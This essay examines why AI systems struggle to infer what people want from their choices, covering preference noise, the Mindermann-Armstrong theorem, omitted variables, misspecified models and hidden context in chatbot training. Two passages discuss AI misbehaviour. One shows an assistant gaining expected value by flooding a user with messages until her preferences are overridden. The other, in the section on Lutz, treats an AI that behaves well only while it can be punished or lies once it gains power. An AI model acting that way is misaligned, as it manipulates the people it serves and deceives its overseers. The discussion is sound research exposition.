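Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a new model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on only 80% of pairs. More than half of this disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed how they decided, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a model exactly. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed set of rules, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. The researchers take the remaining disagreement as evidence that people changed how they decided, but some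 of it could also come from people who kept the same priorities and answered close questions at random.

A much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each patient in the questions had eight features. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They did so more often when the question involved more trade-offs.

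The researchers then grouped people by the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to each session. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. We would expect such a difference from the noise ceiling, because inconsistent people are harder to predict. But for the unstable group, the models also tended to become less accurate as people answered more questions after training. Purely random answers wouldn't cause this, since they would be as common just after training as later. Either these people's priorities changed, or they became more careless as the study went on.

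People whose answers were stable still came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that a record of choices doesn't show which one happened.

Interviews suggest some of what such records leave out. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their decisions about similar patients. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't express. For example, someone might ignore a patient's drinking unless it exceeds a certain amount. Four people changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said that information about the patients beyond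 the listed features might change their decision.

### What average accuracy can hide

A variable can matter a great deal to a person and hardly affect how many of their choices a model predicts correctly. Rosa's preference depends on rain. On the 100 mornings in the first example, she cycled on 48 of the 50 dry ones and 25 of the 50 wet ones. A model without rain should always predict the bicycle, and is right 73 times. A model with rain is also right 73 times, 48 on dry mornings and 25 on wet ones, whatever it predicts for the wet ones. Including rain does improve a score based on probabilities, like the one for Centaur, because the typical probability that the model gives to her actual choice rises from 56% to 65%.

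Accuracy scores are a poor guide to how well a model predicts choices in situations that are rare in the test. Suppose Rosa never cycles on ice, and two mornings in 100 are icy. Leaving ice out of the model lowers its accuracy by at most two percentage points. If the model is right about 90% of the time, its score on a test of 100 mornings will typically vary by about three points through luck, so researchers could easily miss the drop. But if an assistant relied on this model and woke her early to cycle on those two mornings, she could fall and end up in hospital.

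The answers people choose between may also not differ on a variable. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. If both answers to every prompt reflect traditional values, or both reflect secular ones, we can't tell from people's choices which values they prefer. A model that ignores the difference will then lose no accuracy on that dataset, however much people care about the difference.

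Averages over people can also hide variables that matter for some of them. In the Community Alignment collection, people generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% had the opposite preference. When they let the model learn this preference separately for each person, from up to 16 of that person's conversations, its AUC rose by at most about 1.1%. The overall gain is small, but for nearly one person in five, knowing who is choosing determines whether the model gets the format right.

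In the same collection, an answer that emphasised sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. The researchers read the conversations and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment was probably not the reason, since 75% of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model that leaves out an answer's relevance to the question can predict these choices well, but then give a low score to the same advice when someone asks how to make their home more sustainable.

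## Why predicting choices does not settle what people want

Even if researchers could predict exactly what Rosa would do in any situation, her assistant would still have to work out which of her actions served her aims and which were mistakes. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of this that he called the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable account of what a person wants, even an approximate one, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He called it easy because it assumes away the usual shortages of data and computing power, but he thought it was still far from solved.

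With such a table, the assistant could easily imitate Rosa. But if she would forget to renew her bus pass, an assistant that imitated her would let it expire too. Imitation is useful when the person is an expert, but it can't improve on the person's decisions, and better decisions are much of what people hope to get from AI.

To improve on Rosa's decisions, the assistant has to count some of her behaviour as evidence of what she wants and disregard the rest, and the behavioural model determines which. If she stays in bed too long to cycle and takes the bus, one model may treat the extra time in bed as a mistake and another as a pleasure, though both predict her behaviour equally well. Engineers normally choose between models by their accuracy, but these two are equally accurate.

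Christiano expected that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as describing all of human behaviour. He thought simple models of error could work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Defining what people want as what the human brain evolved to achieve would probably give a goal something like having many descendants, and few people want an assistant that works towards that.

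### One policy, many explanations

Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong proved a formal version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner represents all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as π specifies. They assume the learner already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation can't help.

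The theorem states that:

- for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π;
- for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first statement holds because there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second is true by the definition of "can produce". So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

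Suppose Rosa always takes the bus on wet mornings and cycles on dry ones. Here are three pairs that fit what she does on a wet morning:

| Planner | Reward for the bus | Reward for the bicycle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Bus |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Bus |
| Indifferent: takes the bus if it is wet and cycles if it is dry, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Bus |

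On dry mornings the rewards for the bus and the bicycle are swapped, and all three pairs predict that Rosa will cycle. The pairs make the same prediction for every possible morning, but the right way to help her depends on which pair is correct. When it rains, the assistant should reserve a bus seat for her if she is rational, get her onto her bicycle if she is anti-rational, and do nothing in particular if she is indifferent.

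It is implausible that Rosa is anti-rational, but other explanations that fit her choices are more plausible. For instance, she might enjoy cycling in the rain if she tried it, but take the bus because she overestimates how unpleasant cycling would be.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Behaviour can't reveal whether every reward has been doubled or had the same constant added, but this does no harm because neither change affects which option is best. A learner may also not know why a rational person chose one route over another, but it can find out by watching that person in enough different environments. Mindermann and Armstrong's ambiguity remains even after the learner has seen every environment.

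Not knowing a person's reward function can also lead to high regret, which is the difference between the most reward that any policy could earn and the reward that the chosen policy earns. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. For any reward function R, the best policy for −R is the worst policy for R. The machine's regret under R and its regret under −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst results, so at least one of them must be half of that gap or more. If Rosa's two options are worth 1 and −1 and the assistant doesn't know which is which, the gap is 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1, and always choosing the same option risks a regret of 2.

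### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore asked whether a learner could choose the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for Rosa's policy takes a million bits. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy. If the instruction to do this takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. But the three pairs in the table are hardly longer than the policy. The indifferent planner adds only an instruction to ignore the rewards, and the rational pair adds only an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy would do. If these instructions also take 100 bits each, both pairs are within 200 bits of the shortest possible length.

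The right pair could be just as short, but Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is longer because it has to separate wants from biases in every situation. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to specify how much of each price came from bias. Judgements about what is rational also vary between and within cultures, and sometimes the same person's judgement changes after hearing an argument. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that this part of their case is mostly qualitative, since formally defining a reasonable pair would probably solve the problem.

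Another part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, define its negative by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R gives p(R), which is the original policy. The two minus signs add only a few bits to the pair's description. So even if the right pair were the simplest, a pair with every want reversed would be almost as simple.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair has a one-letter name only if they already knew which pair was right. Mindermann and Armstrong also show that counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the bad pairs. It doesn't help to minimise the length of the reward function alone, because the indifferent pair has the shortest one possible, or of the planner alone, because the rational pair has a very short one.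 Requiring the planner and the reward function to have similar lengths excludes all three pairs but still allows mixtures, such as a Rosa who is indifferent on wet mornings and rational on dry ones.

The shortest program for Rosa's policy may well contain a part that works the way her wants do. But the indifferent pair would contain the same part, inside the planner. The learner would still need a reason other than the program's length to treat that part as what she wants.

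### When the machine can change the behaviour

A complete policy also covers what a person does under pressure. Suppose the assistant can send Rosa so many messages that she takes the 7:40 bus every day. The messages may have made her want to take that bus, or they may have overridden what she still wants. Both explanations fit her behaviour before and after the messages.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that a machine can gain from such interference even if it assigns the first explanation a low probability. Suppose Rosa's commute is worth 10 if the assistant leaves her alone. If it sends the messages, the commute is worth 9 under her original reward function, or 100 if she really now wants the 7:40 bus, because that want is very easy to satisfy. If the assistant assigns this last explanation a probability of 5%, the expected value of sending the messages is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55.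 This is more than 10, so it sends them.

Mindermann and Armstrong define overriding a person's preferences as putting that person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. By this definition, a machine that leaves a biased person alone may also be overriding their preferences, because it could have made them more rational. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the definition doesn't yet include anything like self-determination.

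### Learning people's mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner and the reward function together. Because of the theorem, they needed extra assumptions. Both versions of their method assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, although they noted that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. One version also assumed that the person's reward function was known for some of the tasks, and the other assumed that the person was close to optimal.

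Computer programs stood in for people, moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some programs planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, were diverted by nearby rewards, or misjudged the chance that a move would go wrong. Each type also had a noisy version, making 12 in all. The learner used a neural network to model how the programs planned. When the learner had the reward functions for some tasks, the researchers trained the network on those tasks, then kept it fixed and searched for rewards that would explain behaviour in the rest. When it had none, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

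They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards the method inferred. Averaged over the 12 types, the score was about 90% when the learner knew some rewards and 86% when it started from a perfect planner. The same kind of network scored 80% if it assumed the noisy-choice rule and 67% if it assumed perfect planning throughout.

The researchers also measured how well each method predicted moves on new grids that had the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the program that planned perfectly:

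| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no assumption about rationality | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planning algorithm, optimality assumed | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted the program's moves best was almost useless for inferring its rewards, while the method that predicted moves worst inferred the rewards best. Several moves are often equally good, so the exact move is hard to predict even with the right rewards. The 2.6% figure was the same for all 12 types of program, which suggests that the network put nearly everything it learned into the planner and left the rewards close to arbitrary.

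Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases helped, but that the gain was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network. Better networks could reduce that loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions. The study also provides little evidence about how well the assumptions fit real people, because calculating its scores required true rewards, which would not have been available for real people.

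In a later interview with Daniel Filan, Shah called it unrealistic to know some of a person's rewards. Filan suggested that experimenters could pay people in lottery tickets, since two tickets double the chance of winning and so should be worth exactly twice as much as one. That is true for someone who follows expected utility theory, but the students in Zurich gave small chances too much weight. For real people, then, this way of finding out the rewards depends on another assumption about how they plan.

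Shah also said he had come to see the noisy-choice rule as a reasonable model, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He accepted that it treats mistakes people make regularly as preferences, as the smoking example showed.

Biases can also make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are worth. An optimistic person risks the hole to go for the larger reward, and so reveals which reward is larger. A learner can infer this only if it already knows that the person is optimistic.

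### If only actions count

The defender of under-modelling in the 2022 dispute held that a value that never affects what someone strives for has no place in a utility function. If this means that people want whatever they do, then the rational pair is always right and there is no ambiguity, but nobody can ever make a mistake. If Rosa misses the 8:10 bus because she hasn't heard about the new timetable, she must have wanted to miss it, and the assistant has no reason to tell her about the change. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that inferring preferences from choices in this way is often a good approximation, but point out that failing to achieve a goal doesn't imply wanting to fail.

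The word "strives" makes the defender's position more plausible, because Rosa was striving to catch the bus. But to recognise this, the assistant has to model her as a planner that can fail, and many such planners fit her behaviour. The rule that only actions count is a decision about what to call a preference, and it can't be derived from the table of her actions either.

Some desires may also never affect behaviour. Someone might be too ashamed to act on a wish or even mention it, in which case only their brain would contain any trace of it. Some of these wishes may not deserve much attention, but shame and fear can also stop people from acting on things that matter a great deal to them.

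### The assumptions people share

People judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as to machines, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

A game of poker illustrates how the same choice can fit different desires. Alice has three kings and two tens, a hand that loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call, which means that they show their cards and the winner takes the money. She may call because she wants the money and expects her cards to win. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced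 her that he has the tens.

We could normally find out whether Alice wants Bob or money by watching her in other situations. Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, and suggests looking at how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But he argues that we rely on assumptions about what people are like to interpret all these actions. There could be an agent that wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We dismiss this possibility because we can't imagine a human being like that.

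Armstrong therefore describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". For instance, people mostly agree about when someone is angry, and they mostly agree that being drunk makes people less rational. He thinks researchers can extract shared assumptions like these and give them to a machine, which could then use them to infer anyone's values.

A commenter objected that these assumptions are as hard to identify as preferences. To learn from Bob's behaviour how he interprets Alice, a machine needs a model of how his judgements affect what he does, and of when he is wrong about her. Armstrong agreed that the assumptions would be no easier to extract, but he didn't think either problem was insoluble. The objection seems right as far as the theorem goes. But the machine doesn't have to infer everything, because its designers are people too and can write down some assumptions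 themselves, such as that drunk people make worse decisions. These assumptions may still be wrong, since people can agree because they share a prejudice.

Armstrong's other idea is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose two programs play Alice's hand. One estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call here, but anyone who reads the code would say that the first wants to win and the second wants to lose. The theorem is only about behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning from the code. But we have to assume that the variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the parts of a brain have no such labels.

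For people, Armstrong proposes looking for moments when someone imagines a situation and judges an outcome in it to be better or worse. The commenter replied that neuroscientists can't yet identify such judgements and don't seem likely to within ten years. Even if they could, someone who imagines how a friend would feel has the friend's judgements in their head as well as their own, so researchers would need a rule for telling the two apart. Despite these doubts, the commenter was more optimistic about this approach than about any other kind of value learning.

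### Doing without a single true answer

If Steiner is right that people have no built-in utility function, there is no true one for a learner to miss, so it can describe people by whatever goals are most useful. For example, knowing only that Rosa hates getting wet lets us predict a lot of her behaviour.

This answers part of the theorem. The rational and indifferent pairs in the table are long, because stating either one requires Rosa's entire policy. A rough model with a few ordinary goals is much shorter and still predicts well. But "Rosa loves getting wet and always does what she likes least" makes the same predictions as "Rosa hates getting wet and does what she likes most", and is about as short. To reject the first description, we must assume that people generally pursue what they want, which hardly anyone would dispute.

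Choosing between plausible explanations is harder. Rosa may like the bus, or she may want to cycle but oversleep. Both explanations are short and help predict what she will do. If there is no fact about which is right, the assistant can look for actions that are good on either explanation, such as asking her in the evening whether to wake her early. An assistant that aims to serve only some of her values will face fewer such choices.

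### The claim that alignment is impossible

The philosopher Matt Lutz makes a broader argument in *AI Alignment Is Impossible* (2026), an essay in the online magazine Persuasion. He considers two ways an AI might come to care about people, one of which is by reasoning that it should. Lutz rejects this because, as David Hume argued, reasoning from facts about the world doesn't by itself give anyone a principle of action. People get from facts to moral conclusions with the help of an evolved sympathy for each other, and whether an AI could have such sympathy is the question at issue.

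Engineers might instead train an AI with rewards and punishments. Lutz replies that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. An AI punished for bad behaviour might learn not to do bad things, or it might learn not to get caught. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* similarly compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule "tell humans the truth until you gain power over humanity at a particular moment, then lie".

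Unlike Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, which holds even when the learner has complete data, Lutz's argument depends on the data being finite. It would therefore apply equally to a prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow. Preferring simple rules does help in such cases. A rule that includes a date is longer than one that doesn't, and the theorem of Blumer and colleagues shows that a learner can get most new cases right from a limited number of examples. Lutz is right that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but that doesn't make alignment impossible.

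The example about getting caught is more serious. "Behave well when humans can punish you" is a short rule, and it fits all the training data if humans could punish the AI throughout training. Blumer's theorem assumes that new cases resemble the training examples, so it doesn't cover an AI that has escaped human control. Preferring simple rules may not help in that case, and engineers would need other evidence, perhaps from inside the system.

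Lutz's argument is also about what an AI will learn to care about, whereas the theorem is about whether an observer can tell what a person cares about. An AI could know exactly what Rosa wants without caring, or care a great deal and be wrong about what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong also compare their result to Hume's point about facts and values, but they are more hopeful. They think a few minimal assumptions and enough data might be sufficient to tell what a person cares about.

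### What other data could add

More detail about behaviour can't solve this problem, because the theorem holds even when the learner knows everything about a person's behaviour. Adding rain, sleep and mood to the model of Rosa improves its predictions, but every pair that matches those predictions remains possible. To narrow the possibilities, the learner needs an assumption about how the data relate to what Rosa wants.

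Rosa's statements about her wants are already in Christiano's table, since answering a question is something she does. They help only if we assume that she is usually sincere and knows what she wants. On that assumption, saying she wishes she cycled more makes it less likely that she simply likes the bus. But she may say it to sound healthy. If she also bought an alarm clock that she has to get out of bed to switch off, that would be better evidence. Even then, we are assuming that she judges better in the evening, when she sets the alarm, than in the morning, when she regrets it.

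Brain data would add information that behaviour doesn't provide, because two people can behave identically and have different brains. Brain scans might show that Rosa feels disappointed every time she wakes too late to cycle. To infer what she wants from this, we would have to assume that the scans show disappointment, and that her disappointment is better evidence of what she wants than her pleasure in staying in bed. Scientists can test the first assumption, for instance by comparing scans with what people report, if they trust the reports, but the second assumption is normative.

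The table also includes what Rosa would say after thinking about her commute for a week with all the relevant facts. We might let this considered view overrule her habits if we assume that reflection corrects more mistakes than it introduces. But we would also have to choose how she reflects, including who she talks to and what she reads. Suppose the assistant could predict what she would conclude after each of ten sensible ways of reflecting. If all ten led her to want to be woken early, the assistant could wake her early without knowing which way was best. If only five did, more data about her behaviour would not settle the question, and she or someone else would have to decide which way of reflecting to trust.

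## How missing variables distort what is inferred

A learner can avoid the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong described by assuming, for instance, that Rosa usually takes the option she values more. But if its model leaves out something that affects her choices, it may infer her values wrongly, and more data of the same kind won't correct the mistake. Unlike random errors, the effect of a missing variable often doesn't cancel out as data accumulate.

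### Where a wrong model settles

Many learning programs use maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. Given enough data, this method normally finds the true model if it is among those considered. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) shows that when the true model is not among them, the estimate still converges under fairly general conditions, but to the wrong model that is closest to the truth.

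A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), derives this result in a few lines. "Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = average of [ln g(x) − ln f(x)]

where g(x) is the true probability of an observation x, f(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and the average is over observations as they really occur. D is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. Since ln g(x) doesn't depend on the model, the model with the smallest D is the one with the highest average ln f(x). Maximum likelihood picks the model with the highest average ln f(x) in the data, which approaches the true average as the data grow.

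In the first example, Rosa cycled on 96% of dry mornings and 50% of wet ones, and half the mornings were wet. If these are her true probabilities, the closest model that omits rain gives her a 73% chance of cycling every morning. The typical error in estimating this figure falls from 4.4 percentage points after 100 mornings to 0.44 points after 10,000. The assistant therefore becomes more certain of the 73% figure as it sees more mornings, even though the figure is too low for dry mornings and too high for wet ones.

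A Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to models and updates them as data arrive, has the same problem. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that such a learner's beliefs may never settle on one model. Suppose Rosa is equally likely to cycle or take the bus, but the assistant considers only the possibilities that she cycles 40% or 60% of the time. Each bicycle trip multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each bus trip divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even and she happens to cycle on 55 of the first 100 mornings, they reach about 58 to 1 for 60%. A later run of bus trips can make the assistant just as sure of 40%.

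Even when an estimate is good, the learner's confidence in it can be badly wrong. Suppose the assistant estimates Rosa's average rating of a route, and assumes that single ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point when the true figure is 10. Its 95% interval for the average will be a tenth of the right width and contain the true average only about 16% of the time. More ratings don't raise that percentage, because they shrink the interval and the typical error at the same rate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, use an example of this form to show that such intervals can contain the right value almost never or almost always, depending on how the assumed variation differs from the true variation.

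### A weight with the wrong sign

The closest wrong model can also reverse what a person wants. Suppose Rosa rates cycle routes by the rule

value = speed + 2 × safety

with speed and safety both measured from the average for her city. The faster routes follow main roads, so safety falls by 0.8 on average for each extra unit of speed. Her assistant has no variable for safety, and fits a straight line to her ratings using speed alone. An extra unit of speed adds 1 to the value directly, but the loss of safety that usually comes with it takes away 2 × 0.8. The fitted weight on speed is therefore

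1 + 2 × (−0.8) = −0.6

and the assistant concludes that Rosa dislikes speed.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It occurs when the missing variable affects the ratings and is correlated with a variable in the model. If safety were uncorrelated with speed, the assistant would predict her ratings less accurately than it could with safety included, but would give speed the correct weight of 1. If safety fell by 0.5 for each unit of speed, the two effects would cancel out, and the assistant would conclude that she didn't care about speed.

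The wrong weight does no harm while fast routes remain dangerous. But suppose the city builds protected lanes that make every route equally safe, at the old average level:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Rosa's value | Assistant's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, before | +1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Back streets, before | −1 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Main road, after | +1 | 0 | +1 | −0.6 |
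| Back streets, after | −1 | 0 | −1 | +0.6 |

The assistant rightly sends her through the back streets before the change, but it continues to do so afterwards, when she would prefer the main road by 2 units.

Adding safety to the model may not be enough to correct this. If every old route had exactly the safety that its speed predicts, weights of 1 for speed and 2 for safety would fit the old ratings perfectly, but so would −0.6 and 0, or 0 and 0.75. The assistant can choose between them only if some routes have the same speed but different safety.

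A missing variable can also determine how much another one matters. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has learned to ignore a stove, which then becomes hot. The user preferred safety to efficiency all along, and the heat only made the robot's distance from the stove important. Many methods would nonetheless have the robot learn a new reward function, as if the user's preferences had changed. In experiments with simulated users, a model that separates the lasting preference from the changing importance of each feature needed a tenth as many questions to reach the same accuracy. The robot still has to record the stove's temperature, or it can't tell when distance matters.

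### What a person knew and planned

Beliefs and plans also affect behaviour, but a camera or a log of clicks doesn't record them. Steinhardt and Evans collected examples of the resulting errors in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For example, someone might walk to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant will rule out the obvious explanation, that the person wanted a drink, and may infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner may infer that they enjoy resetting them.

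Sometimes an act has several possible explanations, only some of which involve mistaken beliefs. A person who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Each explanation implies something different about what the person wants. The learner may also be wrong about what counts as a choice. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the blow may be no evidence of the pilot's values, but a program that labels actions in videos still has to classify it.

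In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much she values having it done. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day or not at all.

Many people behave like Alice because they discount hyperbolically, which means that the value of an outcome drops steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. Suppose work seems only half as unpleasant to her if she can leave it until tomorrow. The reward is so far away that one more day makes little difference to its value, so each morning she prefers to start tomorrow. On the ninth day she can't wait any longer, so she has to weigh the full unpleasantness of the work against the reward, and she writes the paper if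 she cares about it enough.

The researchers compared two learners that observed Alice day by day. One assumed that she was rational apart from an unknown amount of random error, as the Boltzmann rule does. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that the paper wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finally wrote it, the learner could explain her behaviour only as largely random, so after nine days of observation its estimate of how much she cared was almost back where it had started. The other learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and never became confident that she didn't care. A longer deadline would have widened the difference, because the first learner would have counted each extra day of waiting as further evidence of indifference.

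A model can also predict behaviour very well while being wrong about values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work will predict 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but would score only 98% if it wrongly predicted two days off. A researcher who chose between these two by accuracy would pick the first, which is wrong about what the person values. If a short-cut to the goal then appeared, that model would predict that the person would keep doing the boring work, and an assistant that relied on it might not mention the short-cut.

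One could object that real behaviour contains more clues. People who study for an exam concentrate on what the exam covers, and people who study for pleasure probably don't, so the right model should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans thought this reasonable, but pointed out that richer models had predicted less well than simple ones before. Linguists expected programs that represented the grammatical structure of sentences to predict text best, yet programs that used only the previous few words had done better. That example is less worrying now, because today's language models have learned a great deal about grammar from being trained to predict text, without having grammar trees built in. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training for accuracy can lead to a better understanding of what lies behind the behaviour, but it won't if the data contain few cases where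 that understanding improves the predictions.

Many companies also have short records of a large number of people, rather than long records of a few. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6% may have switched to them while 4% switched away. Polls that sample different people each time can't show which happened. A company that sees each commuter for only a day has the same difficulty telling whether people on the bus ride it habitually or are trying it once.

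### Options the person never had

A choice shows what someone prefers only relative to what else they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in bright packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

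They tested such errors with simulated people, who showed a robot the best path they could across a grid containing patches of lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had chosen from a different list of paths. Here, regret is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. The researchers tried 24 combinations of lists for each kind of error:

| Where the best path was | How the robot's list differed from the person's | Average regret |
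|---|---|---|
| On both lists | It left out some of the person's paths | 0.04 |
| On both lists | It added paths the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| On both lists | It did both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | It added paths the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | It did both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the robot usually took an equally good path. When the best path was on both lists, the average was also close to zero. A theorem in the same paper partly explains this. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either list, and the robot is as likely to mistake list X for list Y as to mistake Y for X. If the first mistake gives a regret of 3, the second must give a regret of −3, so the average is zero. A mistake can help because a wrong list sometimes makes the robot more confident of something that happens to be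 true. But real mistakes may not balance like this. A designer who knows every route on the map could easily make the same mistake repeatedly by assuming that people know them all too.

The last kind of error was disastrous in some runs, with a regret of nearly 25 in the worst. Suppose a flood closes Rosa's usual quiet 20-minute path, leaving her a busy 40-minute road and an even busier 50-minute one. She takes the 40-minute road. Her assistant doesn't know about the flood or the 50-minute road, and thinks she could have taken the quiet path or a fairly quiet 30-minute road. Of the routes it thinks she had, she took the longest and busiest, so it infers that she likes long rides in heavy traffic. In the experiments, a robot similarly inferred that a person wanted to spend as long as possible in lava. If the assistant had known about the 50-minute road, it would at least have seen Rosa reject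 a longer, busier road.

A more ordinary mistake had a smaller effect in another test. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at a square called the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as where something ends. The robot also considered a path that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava entirely. It treated the person's failure to choose this path as evidence about what they wanted, and its regret was 0.67.

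The assistant can detect some of these errors. If Rosa takes a road that isn't on the assistant's list, the list must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. But when the list includes options that she didn't have, her choice is always one the assistant considered possible, so it gets no obvious sign of the error.

### Differences that nobody recorded

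Companies that train chatbots usually combine judgements from many people, and the trained model may have no variable for who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't available to the model. This includes who the person is, the day of the week, the instructions they were following, and any passing mistake.

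They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while it is worth 20 to the others. The average value of showing it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But users prefer not to see it in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

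When people compare two options, the trained model in effect follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with more than two options, the model ranks them by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The rule counts how often people prefer an option, not how strongly. It also gives people a reason to lie. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can vote against its closest rival, even when they prefer that rival to the option it is being compared with.

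Hidden context can distort a model's ranking of options when it affects some options more than others, as family income does with the Pell Grant. If it instead adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every option, independently for each, the model still ranks them by their average value.

Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the average. If the information were worth 2 to poorer students instead of 20, the average would be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be better. Yet the comparisons would be the same, with 80% against and 20% in favour. Asking people to rate each option could distinguish the two cases, because a model fitted to ratings in the usual way recovers the average. This assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving more weight to whoever feels most strongly can be dangerous.

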